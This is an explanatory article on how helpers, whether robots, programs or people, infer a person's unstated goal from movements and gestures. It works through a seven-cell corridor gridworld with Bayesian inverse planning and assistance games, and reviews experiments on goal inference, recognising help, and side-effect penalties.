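# How agents infer that a person wants help from actions and gestures alone

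## The problem of helping someone who has not said what they want

Proactive assistance is help given without a request. The helper, which may be a program, a robot or another person, shares a space with someone who has an unstated goal. It has to infer that goal from the person's movements, pauses and gestures, and decide whether it can usefully help. Research on the problem comes from robotics, automated planning and cognitive science. Much of it uses very small simulated worlds, in which either a real participant or a program plays the person being helped.

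An agent could wait for people to ask for help, or ask them what they want, but both burden them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) argues that instructing a household robot action by action does not scale, because giving the orders becomes a chore. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a mobile robot near a worker who is concentrating on a task. The robot cannot keep interrupting, so it has to rely on what it can see, such as whether the worker is heading for the loading area.

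### A corridor with a door

In this example, a corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. A person stands in cell 4. A chair is in cell 1, and cell 7 ends in a closed door with a parcel just behind it. The person may want the parcel, or may want to sit in the chair in quiet, and noise comes in whenever the door is open. A helper stays by the door and can open it, close it or do nothing. The person can also open and close the door, but only from cell 7.

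| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | End of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | | | person | | | | closed door, parcel behind it |

The corridor is a single-row gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells in which agents move one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares the layout of gridworlds to a chess board. It describes a set of them, each at most ten cells by ten, built at the AI company DeepMind to test learning programs for unsafe behaviour.

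A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. In the corridor, it records the person's cell, whether the door is open and whether the person has the parcel, so there are 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 states. An *action* is something an agent can do in one time step. The person can move left or right, stay put, work the door from cell 7, or pick up the parcel. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For someone who wants the parcel, one line of a policy might be "in cell 4 with the door closed, step right nine times in ten and otherwise stay put." *Cost* is the penalty the person accumulates along the way, here 1 for every time step. The *goal* is the outcome the person is trying to bring about. None of the 28 states records it, so a helper can know the full state without knowing the goal.

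Alone, the person needs five steps to get the parcel: three to move, one to open the door, and one to pick it up. If the helper opens the door while the person walks, the person needs four.

### Three questions, and why one answer does not settle the others

The helper has to know what the goal is, whether help is wanted, and which action would help.

Moving from cell 4 to cell 5 suggests that a person isn't heading for the chair, since the move takes them away from it, while standing still in cell 4 gives little evidence about their goal. Bayesian inference turns such observations into a probability for each goal.

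Suppose the helper has correctly inferred that the person is on the way to the parcel. The person may still prefer to open the door themselves, perhaps to check who is outside first, and the step to cell 5 looks the same either way. Many robot systems avoid this difficulty because they respond to a request. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) sorts systems by what triggers the help: an explicit request such as a command, an implicit request such as a look or a partial steering movement that indicates a goal, or no request at all. With either kind of request, the person has in effect invited the robot to act. Without one, the robot must also infer whether its help is wanted, and people notice when a system infers this badly. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that uses sensors to track the user's surroundings, and reports how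 20 participants rated it against rival systems. Some of the rivals offered help with subway advertisements to participants who were busy with their phones and had no use for it. Asking first did not solve the problem, because participants often found a general question about whether they needed help to be an unnecessary interruption.

To judge which action helps, Patel and Chernova propose comparing what happens with the robot present to what would have happened without it. The robot's presence is worth ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of the goals the person completes and ΔC is the change in the total cost of completing them. The difference can be negative, because a wrong action may leave the person with something to undo.

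In the corridor, a wrong guess can add far more steps than a right one saves. Opening the door for someone who wants the parcel saves them one step. Opening it when someone is already sitting in the chair for quiet adds thirteen steps if they have to close it themselves (six cells to the door, one step to close it and six cells back). A helper that opened the door whenever it was 90 per cent sure the person wanted the parcel could therefore do harm on average, since 0.9 × 1 is less than 0.1 × 13. The average result is much better if the helper quickly corrects its own mistake.

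*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment on a grid of 49 cells, each with four doors. A person fetches wood, food or gold, and after each of their actions a helper program may open one door. Twelve computer science graduate students took part. The program reduced the number of actions they needed by just over half, while opening doors at random would have reduced it by about a quarter. Opening a wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the program had no reason to hold back and never did. The result is good evidence that a program can infer a person's goal from a few steps on a grid, but it doesn't show when a helper should leave a door alone.

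### The assistance game

The standard formal description of the situation is the *assistance game*, a two-player game in which both players are scored by the person's goal but only the person knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title. The ingredients are

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
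- a rule giving the probability of each next state, once both players have acted;
- a set of possible goals, with θ standing for the true one;
- a reward R(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a, the helper's action b and the goal;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

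The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, θ. The person learns both, but the helper learns only the state. At every time step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. Both try to maximize the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ). In the corridor, θ is either "parcel" or "quiet", and the reward can be minus the person's cost.

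A helper can share a person's score without taking over the person's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from someone's behaviour that they want coffee in the morning. The robot should not end up wanting coffee itself. Its objective is always for the person to do well, and over time it learns what that consists of.

Fern and colleagues had already modelled assistance with a hidden goal, visible states and a helper allowed to do nothing. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, following a fixed policy however the helper interprets it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat that as a special case of a game in which the person is also a player, who can choose an action partly for what it will reveal. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, describe the person's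 actions as both earning reward and signalling the hidden goal, and these roles can conflict. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, distinguish a person who acts as if alone from one who anticipates how the helper will read each move. Finding the best pair of policies for the person and the helper is a separate and harder problem.

Unlike a helper that must infer what someone wants, one told to "open the door" can obey without knowing why the person wants it open. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always follows orders with one that treats each order as evidence of the person's preferences and acts on its best estimate of them. They proved that, given a correct model of the person, the second robot does at least as well on average, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the person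 never gives a mistaken order. In simulations, however, the obedient robot could do better when the other robot's model left out something the person cared about, so they recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. A helper without orders cannot fall back on obedience. If its list of possible goals includes carrying a parcel through the door but not keeping the room quiet, no command will correct it, and the closest it can come to obeying is to leave the door as it is.

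Patel and Chernova grade robots by how much they don't know about the person they are helping. At the lowest level, the robot knows both the person's goal and the policy the person will follow to reach it. At the next level, it knows the goal but has to learn the policy. At the top level, which they call unprompted proactive assistance, it knows neither. The corridor is a mild case of the top level, because the helper knows there are only two possible goals.

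### Implicit and explicit communication

*Implicit communication* is information that reaches a partner through ordinary actions or positions. *Explicit communication* uses words or agreed signals. Usage varies a good deal, though, and *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) sets out the rival definitions. Some researchers count whatever the sender conveys deliberately as explicit. Others also require that the message be unambiguous. Campos and Adorno classify a signal by whether the receiver can read it directly or has to interpret it. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), a study of programs that learn to act together, concentrates on signals that agents give by their physical position. This definition requires no intention, which is convenient when a program plays the person, since it is hard to say what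 a program intends by a movement.

The most implicit signals are movements that a person makes only to reach a goal. For example, a person walks in a certain direction because a parcel lies that way, and a helper who sees this learns something about the person's goal, even though the person wasn't trying to communicate it.

People sometimes adjust a goal-directed movement so that someone else will understand it. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass to the left so that a teammate can tell it early from a pass to the right. In their theory, exaggerating takes more effort but benefits the player if the teammate recognises the action sooner, and how far to exaggerate depends on this trade-off. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the better-informed partner stopped exaggerating once the other's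 uncertainty had fallen. The review *Joint Action* describes experiments in which only one of two partners knew the target, and that partner similarly raised their movements higher than necessary. Robots can also move in this way. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), a robot carries an object with a human user and chooses its motion partly to reduce uncertainty about the route the pair will take.

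These shaped movements are deliberate, so they are explicit under definitions based on intention. Under the definition at the start of this discussion, however, they are implicit, because they use the same channel as the action itself and have no agreed code.

Pointing is one of the more explicit signals. Pezzulo and colleagues note that it uses a channel of its own, and the gesture does not itself move anyone closer to the parcel. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) lists pointing and nodding among explicit signals. Campos and Adorno also class pointing as explicit, but they class gaze and where someone stands as implicit. Pointing is still less specific than an instruction. If the person in cell 4 points to the right, the helper has to decide whether they mean the door or the parcel, and what they want done with it.

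An observer also has to tell whether a movement is meant to communicate or serves a practical goal. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants watched a point moving on a plane, were told it was a person walking, and rated how likely it was that the movements were meant for an onlooker. Ratings rose when the path made little sense as a way of getting anywhere, and rose further when the movements were repeated. When added borders gave the same paths a practical explanation, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. By that reasoning, someone who steps back and forth between cells 5 and 6 three times is probably trying to tell the helper something, because neither the chair nor the parcel explains the pacing.

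### Why researchers use grids, and what a grid leaves out

Researchers know a person's goal in a grid-world experiment because they set it, whereas in a real kitchen they can only guess at it or ask later. Fern and colleagues showed each participant the goal at the start of a trial and hid it from the helper program, so they could check each of the program's guesses. Researchers can also score every action. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the helper fetches a key and unlocks a door, which reduces the number of steps a simulated person needs to reach the goal behind it from 17 to 11.

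The size of the world also affects how hard it is to find the best way to help. *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition* (2022) maps every state of a one-row world with five cells, one agent and one movable object. The 49-cell grid with doors has 245 states, few enough for a computer to work out the best action in each state for every goal. This holds only while the goal is known. Fern and colleagues proved that when the goal is hidden, finding the helper's best policy is PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no random effects. No fast general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

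Leike and colleagues give two further reasons for using their own grids: they make the learning problem very simple and limit confounding factors. They concede that the grids are highly abstract and treat them as a minimal check, since a method that fails on a grid is unlikely to work anywhere harder. Success on a grid is weaker evidence of how a method will perform in harder environments.

A grid leaves out much of what people rely on when they help each other. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) describes recordings in which a person sits down holding their lower leg, or slumps back onto a sofa, and a robot comes over and stays nearby. In the corridor, both would be the same state, "person in cell 1". People in the corridor also have few ways to shape their movements for an observer, because a step along a single row has no height or speed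 to exaggerate. They can only pause or double back.

The helper in a grid also usually starts with a complete list of goals. Patel and Chernova know of no method that generates its own list, and they point out that real people pursue several goals at once and are influenced by hunger, tiredness and habit. People also change their behavior in response to help. When Patel and Chernova replaced a fixed model of the person with a person simulated by a language model, who adapted to the robot, earlier methods did far worse, and some added more work than they saved. Someone in the corridor who notices that the door opens whenever they step to the right may start stepping right to open it, and the step then means something different.

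## Working out a goal from a person's movements

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal by working out which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. People usually take fairly direct routes to what they want, so an observer can reason backwards from the route to the destination. The method turns this everyday reasoning into a calculation that a helper can repeat after every step.

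### The calculation

The helper starts with a list of candidate goals and a *prior*, the probability it gives each goal before seeing the person act. For each goal, it works out how likely a roughly rational person would be to take each available action. When the person acts, the helper raises the probability of the goals that made that action likely. The updated probabilities, called the *posterior*, serve as the prior for the next step.

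To make "roughly rational" exact, let C(s, a, g) be the cost of the cheapest way to reach goal g from state s when the person begins with action a. The probability that the person chooses a is

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β·C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β·C(s, a′, g))

where the sum runs over every action a′ the person could take. This rule is a *softmax policy*. It makes cheap actions likelier than expensive ones without ruling any of them out. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the person picks the cheapest action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never leave the best route.

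After the person has taken actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The helper calculates the right-hand side for every goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses nearly the same two formulas, except that the person acts on their belief about the state.

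Suppose that β = 1 in the corridor example and that the helper initially considers the parcel and the quiet chair equally likely goals. The person starts in cell 4, as before. Opening the door and picking up the parcel add the same two steps to every option and cancel out of the formula, so the table counts only the steps to cell 7 or cell 1.

| Action in cell 4 | Steps to cell 7 | Probability if they want the parcel | Steps to cell 1 | Probability if they want quiet |
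|---|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 3 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.09 |
| stay | 4 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.24 |
| move left | 5 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |

A step to the right is e², or about 7.4, times as likely from someone who wants the parcel as from someone who wants quiet, because the two costs differ by 2. With equal priors, the posterior for the parcel is 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 0.88. The next step, from cell 5 to cell 6, multiplies the odds by e² again, which brings them to about 55 to 1 and the posterior to 0.98.

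Standing still is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change the helper's estimate of the person's goal. Neither does a step right followed by a step left. Human observers may take such pacing as a signal, as in the experiment by Royka and colleagues, but the softmax person acts as though nobody were watching. The helper therefore treats the pacing as a series of errors.

The result also depends heavily on numbers the helper must already have. If it knew that this person fetches a parcel on only one day in ten, its posterior would be 0.45 after one step right and 0.86 after two. β matters just as much. A single step raises the posterior from 0.5 to 0.98 at β = 2, but only to 0.73 at β = 0.5. A helper that overestimates how reliably people act will become too confident on too little evidence. The formula also treats every detour as a random slip, although people's mistakes often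 follow a pattern.

### How closely it matches human judgment

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed participants animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Sixteen people rated 99 of these clips.

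The researchers compared the ratings with several models, which they illustrate with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. One model assumes a fixed goal, in which case she may be moving towards it erratically. Another allows the goal to change, so she may have changed her mind. A third allows a stop on the way to the final goal, so she may have finished an errand and be on her way to something else. The researchers also tested a simpler rule that involves no planning, which is that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards.

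In a second experiment, 16 other people watched a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths taken by one alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Assumption about the goal | Present goal | Earlier goal | New route |
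|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule's correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment is weak evidence against inverse planning, because every model gives much the same answer for most of those clips. The clips in which the dot could go either through the gap or around the wall are more informative. A dot heading for B would have saved time by using the gap. When it went around instead, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest steps fitted both goals equally well. Under the last-movement rule, the two were about equally likely. If the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. People evidently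 take account of the whole path, including the routes the dot could have taken and didn't, but they let strong new evidence override it.

In the third experiment, when an alien started from several places and always passed through the same out-of-the-way square, participants expected it to go there again. They expected this sooner when the detour was bigger. The fixed-goal model predicted a direct route every time, and the changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal that could happen anywhere.

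No single assumption about goals best matched participants' judgments in all three experiments, but in each one, the best-matching assumption also made the displayed paths most probable. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers infer the kind of goal as well as the specific goal, and a helper could do the same. The best model's β also varied, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, so a designer can't simply look up a typical person's β. Before the second experiment, the researchers had told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led them to expect more erratic movement.

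These experiments are strong evidence that people's judgments about movement in simple mazes resemble inverse planning, but much weaker evidence that inverse planning can be used to infer what real people want. The researchers designed the paths, and in the first two experiments they gave participants the list of goals. They also scored the models on agreement with observers' judgments, not on whether the alien really wanted A or B.

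### Recognising help and hindrance

The same approach can be used to infer whether one agent is trying to help another. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define helping as acting to raise another agent's expected reward, and hindering as acting to lower it. An agent with such a goal receives

ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (the cost of its own action)

The agent helps if ρ is positive and hinders if ρ is negative. The size of ρ measures how much it cares about the other agent compared with its own effort. Unlike the helper in an assistance game, this agent takes its own effort into account and may decide that helping is not worth it.

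An observer can use this definition to recognise help without knowing in advance what it looks like. One agent might help another by pushing it towards an object, clearing an obstacle or getting out of the way. To distinguish help from hindrance, the model predicts what the agent would do if it wanted to help, to hinder or to get an object for itself. It does this for each thing the other agent might want, then scores the observed movements with Bayes' rule as before.

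Ullman and colleagues tested the model with 24 scenarios in a maze containing a flower and a tree. Half of the scenarios also had a boulder. In each scenario, a program moved a small agent and a large one. The small agent's goal was to reach the flower or the tree, while the large agent's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. The large agent could push the boulder and the small agent, and the small agent's moves failed about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers cut each scenario at four points to make 96 clips. Twenty adults watched the clips and chose which of the four goals the large agent had.

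For comparison, the researchers built a model that used ten visual cues and no planning. The cues included how far the large agent had just moved and how close the small agent was to each object, and the researchers fitted their weights to the participants' answers. Inverse planning matched human judgments better on the social goals, with correlations of 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, against 0.67 and 0.66 for the cue model. The cue model did slightly better when the large agent was after an object, at 0.85 for the flower and 0.90 for the tree, against 0.79 and 0.77 for inverse planning. Overall, the two models had similar correlations, 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model.

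The cue model could detect that the large agent was interested in the small one, but often not what kind of interest it was. In one scenario, the large agent steps off an object and blocks the small agent's way. This moved participants' judgments and the inverse planning model's output strongly toward hindering. Eight frames later, the cue model's output still did not clearly favor hindering over helping.

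The cue model also transferred badly to new kinds of scenario. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with human judgments fell to 0.42. In the other direction, it was 0.36. Moving a boulder out of someone's way looks nothing like pushing them towards a flower, so a model that relies only on what help looked like in earlier examples will miss it. For a practical helper, this matters more than the small difference in overall correlations.

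The inverse planning model's definition of help seems to leave out part of what people mean by the word, and its judgments sometimes differed from theirs. In one clip, the small agent is already close to the flower when the large agent comes up behind, pushes it one step closer and then goes to the tree. Participants saw this as help, but the model did not classify it as help because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and the large agent could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that their helping agent acts only if the other has some chance of success, whereas people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to be reached.

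The model's large agent also has an advantage that real helpers lack, because it already knows which object the small agent wants when it plans how to help. Only the observer has to work this out.

### The cost of planning for every goal

To score one step, a helper has to know what the person would do under each candidate goal, so it has to solve a planning problem for each goal. A computer can do this almost instantly for the corridor, but the number of states grows very quickly with more objects. A helper that computes a full policy for each goal in advance also plans for many situations the person will never be in.

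Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) avoid much of this work in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by assuming that a person plans a little way ahead, carries out that part of the plan and then plans again. Their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The program extends a plan only when it runs out or the person ends up in a state the plan doesn't cover. Hypotheses that match the observed movements gain weight, and the program can drop those that match badly.

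The researchers compared the new program with an older method that computes a policy for every goal beforehand. One test used a maze with doors, keys, three gems and roughly 100,000 states. The new program averaged 0.86 seconds per step, and the older method averaged 154 seconds. Three quarters of the way along each path, the new program ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases. The older method did no better than chance because its calculations had not converged within the limit the researchers set.

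The new program loses its advantage when the world is small enough. In a taxi gridworld with only 125 states, planning in advance took 0.16 seconds per step, compared with 2.55 for the new program. Planning in advance was also more accurate late in the journey, at 92 per cent compared with 67. Most experiments on helping use worlds closer in size to the taxi grid than to the maze, so the full calculation is practical for them. The time saved by the new program matters once researchers move beyond such grids.

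Programs generated the paths in those comparisons. In a pilot study, eight people inferred goals from ten paths through the maze, and the program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. The older method's correlation was 0.51, even in a version that received the paths in advance. The researchers also had five people produce paths in the maze and in a block-stacking puzzle. Three quarters of the way through, the program ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the maze and 73 per cent in the puzzle. This is more direct evidence than the program's agreement with human observers, but five people is a very small sample.

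Even if an observer plans less for each goal, the computation still grows with the number of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) give the amount of computation as the number of goals times the planning effort allowed per step times the number of steps. They study a game in which one person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. With 9 to 11 blocks, there can be 150 to 800 possible English words.

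The program considers only a few of the possible words. It proposes words that would complete the letters already in place, then uses inverse planning to discard those that no longer make sense given the player's moves. For example, a stack that reads "ink" suggests "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, a program that used only letter patterns would still propose "pink", but inverse planning makes it unlikely because the player would have to take the T off again to use the P.

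One hundred people played the observer. The program scored about 0.35 on a measure of overlap with their guesses when it kept only two guesses at a time. An exact calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, and two halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. People seem to consider a few plausible goals and check them, which would explain how they infer goals so quickly. The task was still hard for the program, which gave the correct word an average probability of only 15 to 18 per cent, about the same as the exact calculation.

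Whether inferring a person's goal is worth the effort depends on how serious a mistake would be. Tchaparov (2021), in *Enabling Collaboration With Intention Inference Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested a helper in gridworlds where a simulated person collects objects. The helper infers which object the person is going for and goes for a different one. Teams with this helper did about as well as the other teams tested when collisions wasted little time, but they did best when collisions wasted a lot of it.

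### When the goal is missing from the list, or changes

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals, so a helper can become almost certain of a goal that the person doesn't have. Suppose the person in the corridor is walking to the door only to check that it is locked, which isn't one of the listed goals. After two steps right, the posterior for the parcel is still 0.98, and after a third it is above 0.99.

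*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that most work on robots and human partners still assumes a fixed list of possible goals. Some newer systems add candidate goals as they run. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents what a person intends as a short computer program, which can express subgoals and their order. Other systems use a language model to score goals written as ordinary sentences. The word-guessing program from 2024 also adds goals as it runs, but it has a dictionary and data on which words are common, while no such resource exists for the things people might want to do in a kitchen.

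A different problem arises when the list is complete but the person changes their mind. If the helper assumes a fixed goal, every past step counts as much as the latest one, so it needs as many steps in the new direction as it saw in the old one just to get back to even odds. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give a simple remedy. Before each update, the helper allows for the chance c that the goal has just changed:

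P(g now) = (1 − c) × P(g before) + c/(k − 1) × (1 − P(g before))

Here k is the number of goals. The next table applies this to someone in the corridor who takes two steps towards the door and then turns back towards the chair. Both columns use equal priors and β = 1.

| Latest step | Posterior for the parcel, fixed goal | Posterior for the parcel, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| right, to cell 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
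| right, to cell 6 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| left, to cell 5 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| left, to cell 4 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| left, to cell 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

If the helper assumes a 10 per cent chance that the goal changes at each step, it is undecided after one step back and fairly sure of the chair after two. But this assumption also makes it lose confidence when nothing has changed. If the person had paused in cell 6 instead of turning round, the posterior for the parcel would have fallen from 0.97 to 0.87, although standing still is no evidence against the parcel.

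The same trade-off appears in full-sized robots. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) study people who remotely steer a mobile robot arm while it tries to infer which object they want. They note that a system that assumes a constant goal can get stuck on the first target, while one that detects changes too readily can switch back and forth between two. They therefore add a separate neural network that uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the goal has just changed. When it detects a change, the system reduces the influence of the old target.

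The detector identified 96.9 per cent of changes in where the robot was driving and 99.11 per cent of changes in what it was reaching for, all within half a second. But these figures come from simulated motion towards targets chosen by a language model. On 20 recordings of a real robot, the new system identified the right grasp earlier than its predecessor in 65 per cent of cases, and its average lead over all 20 was 1.73 seconds. The predecessor had already ranked the right object first at the moment of contact in 99 of 100 earlier trials, so the improvement is mostly in speed. Speed still matters for a helper, because a correct inference at the moment of contact comes too late to be of much use.

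In longer tasks, a helper also has to decide which of the person's earlier actions are still relevant to the current goal. A cook who switches from a salad to a stew, for example, can still use the vegetables already chopped. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a cooking task with up to 30 recipes. The robot keeps several candidate subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each fits a known way of making some recipe. If none does, it concludes that the person has probably switched recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that could belong to the new recipe, starting with sets of actions common to many recipes.

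This test relies on the robot having a complete list of recipes. Without one, the robot may be unable to tell a cook who has changed their mind from a cook making a dish that isn't on the list, because in both cases the actions stop fitting any listed recipe.

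## When the same state is harmful for one intention and harmless for another

A helper needs to know the person's goal because the state of the world often doesn't show whether anything is wrong. A marker on the floor is a problem for someone who dropped it and wants it back, but not for someone who threw it there on purpose. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) used pairs of situations like this to test whether infants respond to what an adult is trying to do.

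Twenty-four 18-month-old infants watched a man they had just met attempt ten everyday tasks. Each task had a problem version, in which he ran into trouble, and a control version, in which much the same thing happened but caused him no problem. In the cabinet task, for example, he bumped into the closed doors while trying to put magazines inside. In the control version, he bumped into them while lifting the magazines onto the top. Each infant saw five tasks in the problem version and the other five in the control version, with 12 infants seeing each version of a task.

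When there was a problem, the man looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, then back and forth between the object and the infant for the next ten. He spoke only after that, saying something like "My marker!" He never rewarded or praised an infant for helping.

In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often in the problem version than in the control. They handed over objects the adult couldn't reach, put a fallen book back on its stack, opened the cabinet, and used a flap he didn't know about to get a spoon out of a box. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once, and 84 per cent of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before he had made eye contact or spoken. The other four tasks (Clips, Cap, Chair and Tool) showed no significant difference. The infants may not have understood the goals in those tasks, or known how to help.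 Twelve infants per group may also have been too few to detect a modest difference.

The controls rule out that infants help only because they like picking things up. Earlier studies of children joining in with chores had no such controls, as Warneken and Tomasello point out in *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, so those children may have been doing it for fun. But the two versions of the marker task differ in more than the man's intention, because he also reaches for the marker when he has dropped it. The experiment therefore shows that infants respond to more than the marker's position, but it doesn't show whether they relied on the accident, the reaching or both. It also doesn't test harmful help, since handing back a marker that someone has thrown away is pointless but harmless.

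Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three human-raised chimpanzees. In the reaching tasks, each chimpanzee had up to 13 chances to fetch an object in each version. They fetched it 5, 10 and 9 times when their caretaker was reaching for it, and 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. They did not reliably help with other kinds of problem, even in two extra tasks designed to make the difficulty obvious. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the right response easier to see.

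*Varieties of altruism* also describes a later experiment in which a chimpanzee could release a chain that held a door shut. Chimpanzees released it more often when a groupmate was trying to get through that door than when the groupmate was trying a different door or was absent. The door and chain were the same each time, but opening the door helped only if a groupmate wanted to go through it.

### One open door, two values

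Let V(s, g) be the value of state s to a person with goal g. The value depends on g because the same state can be harmful for one goal and harmless for another. The reward in an assistance game includes the goal for the same reason.

Suppose the door in the corridor is now stiff and takes four steps to open instead of one. If the helper has already opened it, someone who wants the parcel saves four steps, but someone who wants quiet has to put up with noise as bad for them as six extra steps.

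| State | Value if the person wants the parcel | Value if the person wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| door closed | 0 | 0 |
| door open | +4 | −6 |

Suppose a designer gives the helper a score U(s) that depends only on the state. The helper's choice then depends on a single number, U(open) − U(closed). That number must be positive for the person who wants the parcel and negative for the person who wants quiet, so no such score is right for both. The closest compromise, −1, is 5 away from each true value, and a helper using it would never open the door.

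A more detailed description of the corridor doesn't help unless the added details are evidence of the goal. Averaging the two values over the helper's posterior does help, but only because the posterior brings the goal back into the calculation. (How sure the helper should be before it acts is a separate question.)

### Penalties for changing things

One common proposal for preventing damage is to penalise an agent's *side effects*, the changes it causes that aren't part of its task. The agent receives

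(reward for the task) − w × d(s, s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how different they are, and w sets how much the difference matters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual baseline as what would have happened if the agent had taken no action.

In the corridor, doing nothing leaves the door closed. An open door differs from this baseline by the same amount whatever the person wants, so the penalty is the same. If w is large, the helper leaves the door closed even when opening it would save the person 4 steps. If w is small, the penalty does little to stop the helper from opening the door when the person wants quiet.

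*Relative reachability* is a more selective measure, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. It correctly penalises breaking a vase, because no later action can restore the vase. But the helper can close the door again, so a version that counts only permanent losses gives no penalty for opening it and does not account for the noise.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built gridworlds in which leaving everything unchanged is plainly wrong. They based the grids on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The helper is a program whose only explicit reward is for reaching a target quickly. It can smash nearby vats, and in some grids one vat contains a trapped simulated person.

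In one of these grids, a helper with a side-effect penalty left 99.7 per cent of the vats intact and rescued the simulated person in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. When the researchers added a reward for improving the simulated person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8 per cent. With the same penalty and reward, the helper left 99.2 per cent of vats intact in a similar grid where nobody was trapped. It had evidently learned to smash a vat only when someone was inside.

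The helper uses its own experience to estimate how bad the simulated person's situation is. A helper that walks into a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it learns to give that position a low value, and it uses the same value when someone else is there. This works because neither the helper nor the person has anything to gain from being in a vat. It wouldn't work in the corridor, where the value of an open door depends on a goal the helper may not share.

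The penalty also didn't add much when somebody needed rescuing. In a grid with both a trapped person and empty vats that could be spared, the helper with the rescue reward and the penalty left 52 per cent of the vats intact, compared with 56 per cent for a helper with only the rescue reward. In the path that the researchers display for this grid, the helper takes a detour to spare an empty vat, but the averages show no benefit from the penalty.

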